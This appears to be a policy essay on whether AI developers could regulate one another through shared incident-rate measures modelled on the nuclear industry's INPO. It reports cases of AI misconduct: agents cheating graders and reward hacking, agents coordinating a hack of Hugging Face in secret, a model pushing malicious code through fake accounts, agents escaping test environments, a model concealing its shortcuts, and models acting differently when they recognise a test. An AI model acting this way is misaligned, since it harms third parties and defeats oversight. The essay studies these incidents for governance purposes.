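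The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its summer edition, from July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's reviewers include academics such as Sharon Li, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each an F. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety. Four companies' grades had fallen since the winter edition, and only Meta's had risen. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the institute's conclusion that the largest companies had weakened important commitments.

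Ten of the index's 37 indicators concern information sharing, where Anthropic received a B+, the highest mark any company got in any area. Openness helps outsiders judge a company, but a company can describe a danger fully without reducing it. Stelling and colleagues' scores have a similar limit, because a company may fail to keep a written commitment or take precautions it never wrote down. Neither comparison can replace a count of what happened when the models were running.

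### Whether better figures would mean less danger

Cheating rates may track a real hazard. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing carried out a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had coordinated the hack on an unsanctioned message board. Faisal reports that they were looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer, the same behaviour that Gray Swan counts in small tasks. Faisal also describes research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously, so cheating may be a leading indicator of worse conduct.

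NEI could use a risk model to link nuclear indicators to core damage. AI developers have no established equivalent, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that the necessary risk analysis methods may still be under development. Without such a model, developers could base a threshold for unauthorised actions only on what most companies achieve. Staying below that threshold would show that a company was no worse than its peers, but not how likely it was to cause a catastrophe.

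The meaning of an AI indicator can also change over time, whereas a scram in 2020 was much the same kind of event as a scram in 1990. AISI warns that the harm from cheating could grow as models become more capable, even if the rate of cheating stays constant, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Developers could partly address this by grading incidents by severity and reporting a measure of each model's capabilities beside them.

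Another difficulty is that a model can do well on one test and badly on another, which a single safety ranking would conceal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported in September that this OpenAI model attempted such attacks, which tamper with software that others rely on, more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, cheated the least of any model in Gray Swan's results. OpenAI may have fixed the problem between versions, or the two tests may measure different tendencies. Google's newest models were among the strongest on another Gray Swan test, which checks whether agents resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

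### Too few incidents to count

The incidents that matter most are rare, and a small number of tests can miss them. If an agent misbehaves with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 1,000 independent runs is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. At 95% confidence, 1,000 clean runs therefore rule out only rates above about 0.3%. For n clean runs the limit is roughly 3/n, so it takes about 3 million clean runs to rule out a rate above one per million.

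Comparing two companies takes even more data. Suppose one company has one incident per million runs and another has two. A researcher would need about 24 million runs from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

These calculations assume that one agent's behaviour does not affect another's. OpenAI's agents broke that assumption when they planned the Hugging Face attack together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents influence each other by placing them in networks of 256. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. In the extreme case, where either every agent in a network cheats or none does, four clean networks contain more than 1,000 agents but provide only four independent observations, which would rule out only cheating rates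 above about 53%. Companies whose agents work in teams should therefore count teams as well as individual runs.

Developers can count incidents in real use, which is helpful because a popular agent can complete far more runs than an outside tester could pay for. They can also count milder events that happen more often, as nuclear operators do with scrams (rapid reactor shutdowns). Counting milder events works only if they share causes with the serious ones.

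### When training distorts the measure

Training an AI model can distort a safety measure without anyone intending it, whereas a plant manager who puts off necessary work to improve the radiation dose indicator does so deliberately. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

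A company that reported only the openly discussed shortcuts would have shown a large improvement, even though its model had become harder to supervise. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Kouremetis found a milder version of the problem when telling models not to cheat. Stricter instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's own systems, and four models cheated more. A company that counted only improper web searches would have overstated its progress.

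Developers can limit this distortion by judging agents on what they did, such as which files they changed, rather than on what they wrote about it. They can also keep the reported measure out of training, and publish figures that would move in opposite directions if a model learned to hide its behaviour. Pate's advice to read the nuclear indicators as a set matters more here, because training can adjust a model thousands of times to improve one measure before anyone looks at the others.

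### When models recognise a test

A test result is useful only if the model would behave the same way outside the test. AISI (2026) investigated why the agents in its July incident acted as they did. In the most severe case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the episode in simulation. The model frequently concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, if the researchers asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

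A model may behave worse than usual if it thinks its targets are imaginary, and better if it thinks it is being graded. The second possibility is more serious for a ranking because it makes a company look safer than it is. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason. Training may have improved, or the models may have realised they were in a test, and a league table would show the same improvement in either case.

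Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks the situation is simulated. This rule is sensible for a shared indicator because companies could otherwise explain away their worst results. It does not help evaluators interpret good behaviour, which still might not carry over to ordinary use.

Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by changing them regularly. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. But when tests change, this year's results can't be compared directly with last year's. Evaluators could run the old and new tests once on the same models to see how far the scores differ.

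Models may detect that they are being tested, even when the test is new. To find out whether this changes their behavior, evaluators would have to compare the test results with how often the same models misbehave in similar real work. For most agents, only the developer has enough records of that work to make the comparison.

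## Whether AI developers could hold one another to such measures

Because AI developers hold the records, a scheme like INPO's would need them to count incidents honestly, share the results with one another and act on poor ones. Nuclear operators did this partly because they feared a disaster that would hurt them all and partly because an insurer and a strict regulator backed INPO.

### Three proposals that draw on nuclear power

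Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) argue in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* that voluntary safety schemes can reduce the risks of frontier AI without overburdening companies. They draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, using incident statistics, regulatory documents and case histories. Five of their recommendations are for industry consortia such as the Frontier Model Forum, and two are for national regulators. They are mainly interested in a shared body that uses the companies' own money and expertise, and their abstract does not mention common metrics.

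A law requiring developers to insure against catastrophic accidents would strengthen such a body. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes this requirement, ideally with a single specialised insurer that the developers own together. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

Suppose an accident would cost $6 billion, and a $30 million precaution would cut its probability by one percentage point. The precaution saves $60 million on average, so it is worth taking. A start-up with $1.5 billion to lose would save $15 million and would skip it. If six equal companies share their losses through a mutual insurer, the company that pays for the precaution saves only $10 million, because the other five would cover most of the damage. Economists call this weakening of incentives moral hazard. But the mutual as a whole still saves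 $60 million, so the members, who own it, have good reason to make the precaution a condition of cover.

Trout would bar a company from using an insurer that it alone owns. Under that arrangement, no other developer would have a reason to check the company's work. A company that needed insurance to operate could not easily refuse a mutual insurer's inspections, so requiring insurance would bring reluctant developers into self-regulation. An insurer that set premiums according to each company's risk would also need comparable figures, although it could keep them private. INPO's link with NEIL is a precedent, though Peach Bottom suggests that an insurer may not use the unfavorable information it has access to.

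The third proposal comes from *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an opinion article from October 2026 in which Bhardwaj urges AI companies to regulate themselves as the nuclear industry did. Bhardwaj borrows Rees's phrase, writing that the companies increasingly understand that they are "hostages of one another", and describes two dangers. A serious accident would damage the whole industry, which is what Rees meant, and a reckless company could push its rivals to be reckless too. Nuclear utilities had little experience of the second danger, because a badly run plant in Pennsylvania gave a utility in Georgia no reason to lower its standards.

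Bhardwaj and Simpson and colleagues mainly ask for joint action, and only Trout's plan clearly depends on measuring companies against one another. OpenAI's website hosts a blueprint for federal rules that includes a more direct request for comparable reports. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the blueprint's main requirements, including these reports and third-party audits, depend on earlier steps that the blueprint doesn't state. For incident rates, those steps would include agreeing on common definitions.

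### What existed in December 2026

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose early members were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its job is to identify good practice, support research and help members share information with governments and researchers. By 2026 it had an information-sharing initiative and groups working on topics such as cybersecurity and companies' safety policies. This resembles INPO's exchange of operating experience, but the Forum does not inspect or rate its members as INPO does.

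A more ambitious body may follow. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful models before release. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that they had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

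The companies modeled their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, which can fine its members and bar them from the business. American brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA. So far the AI plan includes neither compulsory membership nor government supervision, and nobody has said how the new body would enforce its standards. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that design choices would decide whether a FINRA-style regulator for AI worked.

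The White House obtained a separate set of promises on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) agreed to strengthen their internal controls, accept independent audits and have a board committee review their progress. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House did not announce any way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

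*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists dates that the companies later agreed to. By 31 December 2026, each company should have an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The list includes no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

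None of these arrangements requires comparable figures. Under the White House accord, six companies could each hire a different auditor and write their own internal standards. According to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, the Dumfries House Principles, which several developers accepted in Britain, are ten principles for responsible development. The planned standards body comes closest, because it would set rules for reporting incidents. If it also chose a measure of exposure, its members could calculate incident rates.

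### Whether one company's failure hurts the others

Enough time has passed since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 to see who bore the consequences. The table lists the main ones, along with those of similar incidents.

| Consequence | Who bears it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Class action over the break-in | OpenAI | Filed |
| California's lawsuit | OpenAI | Filed |
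| EU investigations | OpenAI and Anthropic | Planned |
| White House accord | Six signatories | Voluntary |
| Federal instruction to report incidents | AI developers generally | Issued in October |
| Three major bills in Congress | Frontier developers generally | None is law |

The lawsuits target only OpenAI. California alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). If the state wins, OpenAI's rivals will owe nothing, and some of OpenAI's customers may move to them. A household near a troubled nuclear plant could not switch to another utility's reactor as easily.

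The European case is ambiguous. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to investigate both OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems, so Anthropic would be answering for its own incidents, although OpenAI's larger one may have made the Commission quicker to act.

Politicians tend to treat the developers as one industry. Five companies that had no part in the Hugging Face attack signed the White House accord. In October a test model at Anthropic submitted visa applications, which prompted the federal AI task force's first action (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force sent its message to report incidents to AI labs in general (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The three bills would go further,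 each creating a regulator in the Commerce Department and letting the government block dangerous models (Transformer, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

So the fourth premise has some support, but the consequences other companies share are still small. They have made promises and may face new laws, while OpenAI already has to defend itself in court. An executive at a rival company could reasonably conclude that looking after their own company's agents matters more than looking after OpenAI's.

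A worse accident could change that calculation. Camacho notes that the 2011 Fukushima disaster spurred Germany to phase out nuclear power, so German companies lost their reactors because of an accident in Japan. Similarly, an AI system that killed many people might lead governments to restrict every developer. But the developers would have to build their peer system before such an accident, whereas the American utilities built theirs after Three Mile Island.

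### Rivals in a small club

The utilities that founded INPO mostly served separate regions at regulated prices, so they lost few customers by helping one another. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff. RAND, which studied seven American security compliance regimes, including the nuclear one, warns that competitive pressure raises doubts about whether self-regulation is adequate.

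Hausman's disputed finding about reactors suggests that competition need not make companies careless. But an unreliable reactor loses money as soon as it stops, and its owner has to comply with the NRC. An AI developer that delays a model to fix a safety problem may lose customers to a company that doesn't. No American regulator licenses frontier models or can order one shut down, as the NRC can with a reactor.

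Other regulators could apply some of the missing pressure. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the EU market (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers*, 2026). That gives American developers a reason to cooperate, though it would not by itself stop them from running a dangerous model internally.

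The small number of companies makes anonymous comparison hard. Suppose six companies report 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 22 incidents per million runs, and the organiser circulates only the average, which is 6. A company with a rate of 2 can work out that the other five average 6.8, so at least one of them must have a rate more than three times as high as its own. Most people in the industry could probably guess which. But peer pressure doesn't require anonymity, and the six chief executives could look at a named ranking in a closed session, as nuclear executives do.

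American competition law is an obstacle because it discourages rivals from exchanging sensitive information. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

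Companies that compare incident rates remain free to decide what to build and when to release it, unlike companies that agree to slow down. The riskiest figure to share may be the denominator, because the number of agent runs a company completed also shows how much business it does. An independent organiser could collect the counts, calculate the rates and share only the rates with the other members. American antitrust agencies once recommended a similar arrangement to hospitals for surveys of prices and wages, with a third party managing the survey, data at least three months old, and at least five participants, none accounting for more than a quarter of any figure. The agencies withdrew that guidance in 2023, and AI developers might have failed the last condition anyway if one company's agents accounted for most of the runs.

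New guidance could settle much of this without a change in the law. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance seems better, because an exemption wide enough to cover every safety discussion could also protect a cartel.

According to Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, Cohere's chief executive accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the standards body. Every American nuclear operator belonged to INPO from the start. An AI standards body with three members could compare those three, but it would have little influence over a careless developer that didn't join.

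Foreign developers would be harder still to bring in. Trout's insurance mandate could reach companies that do business in the United States, but not a Chinese laboratory that served only Chinese customers. WANO is an encouraging precedent, since its members came from both sides of the Cold War and now include Chinese operators. But nuclear operators could discuss pumps and valves without revealing trade secrets. AI developers regard the inner workings of their models as the source of their lead, and their governments increasingly treat those workings as a matter of national security.

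Open-weight models pose another practical problem. Anyone can download their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so the developer cannot see most runs and cannot report incidents or exposure. The company that runs the agent would have to report them instead, as a utility reports on a reactor that another company designed.

Finally, AI products change much faster than reactors. INPO can visit a plant every two years because most of the equipment will still be there next time. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra within a few months, so a rating from the previous visit could describe a product that few people still used. Developers should probably report monthly and compare lasting features of each company, such as how much of its agents' work it monitors and how quickly it contains incidents. Those features can also deteriorate quickly, but a company's security team, for example,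 mostly stays in place from one model release to the next.

### The oil industry's version of INPO

Oil companies have already faced many of these problems. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 people. The national commission that investigated the disaster looked to INPO as a model, and its report, *Deep Water* (2011), recommended that the industry create a safety institute to develop and enforce high standards. The commission recognised that the model would need changes, since oil companies compete with one another and guard their technology more closely than nuclear utilities do. It also wanted the institute kept separate from the American Petroleum Institute, because that organisation lobbied for the industry.

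The American Petroleum Institute set up the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011. The Center helps companies share lessons, develops methods for auditing their safety management and collects incident data. Its public reports combine members' results, so outsiders can follow the trend but cannot see which companies did badly. The Center did not adopt anything like INPO's regular rating of every member.

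Auditing went further because the government required it. Federal rules adopted in 2013 made offshore operators use accredited outside auditors, and the Center took on accrediting them. Competing companies agreed on common audits and some common figures, but they left out the ranking that put the most pressure on nuclear executives. It is hard to know whether a ranking would have made drilling safer. The example suggests that AI companies left to design their own body will probably choose the parts of INPO that embarrass them least.

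### Who would see the figures and who would check them

INPO's case for confidentiality also applies to AI developers, and the lawsuits against OpenAI strengthen it, because an engineer who admits that a monitor missed an attack could be giving evidence to a plaintiff's lawyer. But confidentiality works reasonably well for INPO because the NRC publishes its own indicators and can act on what it finds. If AI developers kept everything private, no American regulator could do either.

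Public scores reach customers, investors and legislators, but there is little sign yet that they make AI companies improve. More companies' grades fell than rose between the last two editions of the Future of Life Institute's index. A safety grade may have little effect on sales, and executives can dismiss a critic's grade more easily than a comparison they helped design. Two editions of one index don't refute the third premise, but no good evidence from AI supports it.

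The developers could combine the two approaches by exchanging detailed incident reports in private and publishing a few rates for each company. Keeping the reports private would protect engineers who admit mistakes, and publishing the rates would prevent companies from hiding a poor record. Publication would also increase the temptation to undercount, so the published figures would need an audit.

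An auditor can check a count without reading every log. Suppose a company reports 40 unauthorised actions in 10 million agent runs. The auditor closely examines 100,000 of those runs, chosen at random, and finds three unauthorised actions. If the company's count were right, a sample of that size would contain 0.4 on average, and three or more less than 1% of the time. Scaled up to all 10 million runs, the sample gives an estimate of about 300 incidents, with a plausible range of roughly 60 to 880. That estimate is too imprecise for ranking companies, but it is enough to show that this one missed many incidents.

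The auditor would also have to check the number of runs, perhaps against billing records and computer use, and make sure that the company hadn't removed any logs before the sample was drawn. These checks require far more access than a review of written policies, and the White House accord does not guarantee that access.

*Beyond Training* (2026), which assesses ways of overseeing AI models while they run, rates self-regulation the weakest of four governance arrangements. Three of the methods it considers cannot work under pure self-regulation because they need a trusted third party, such as an accredited laboratory or independent auditor, to certify the results. Self-regulation works best for monitoring models' written reasoning, but Google's training accident showed how easily that reasoning can become misleading.

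Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid upsetting its client. The planned standards body could reduce this conflict by certifying auditors and assigning them to companies, although the companies would still fund the body. Government institutes such as AISI are more independent of the companies but need permission to see their logs. METR has investigated OpenAI's agents, but a similar non-profit would need more staff and a right of access before it could audit every developer each quarter. A mutual insurer would have the strongest financial reason to find an undercount, because its other members would have to pay for any accident that followed.
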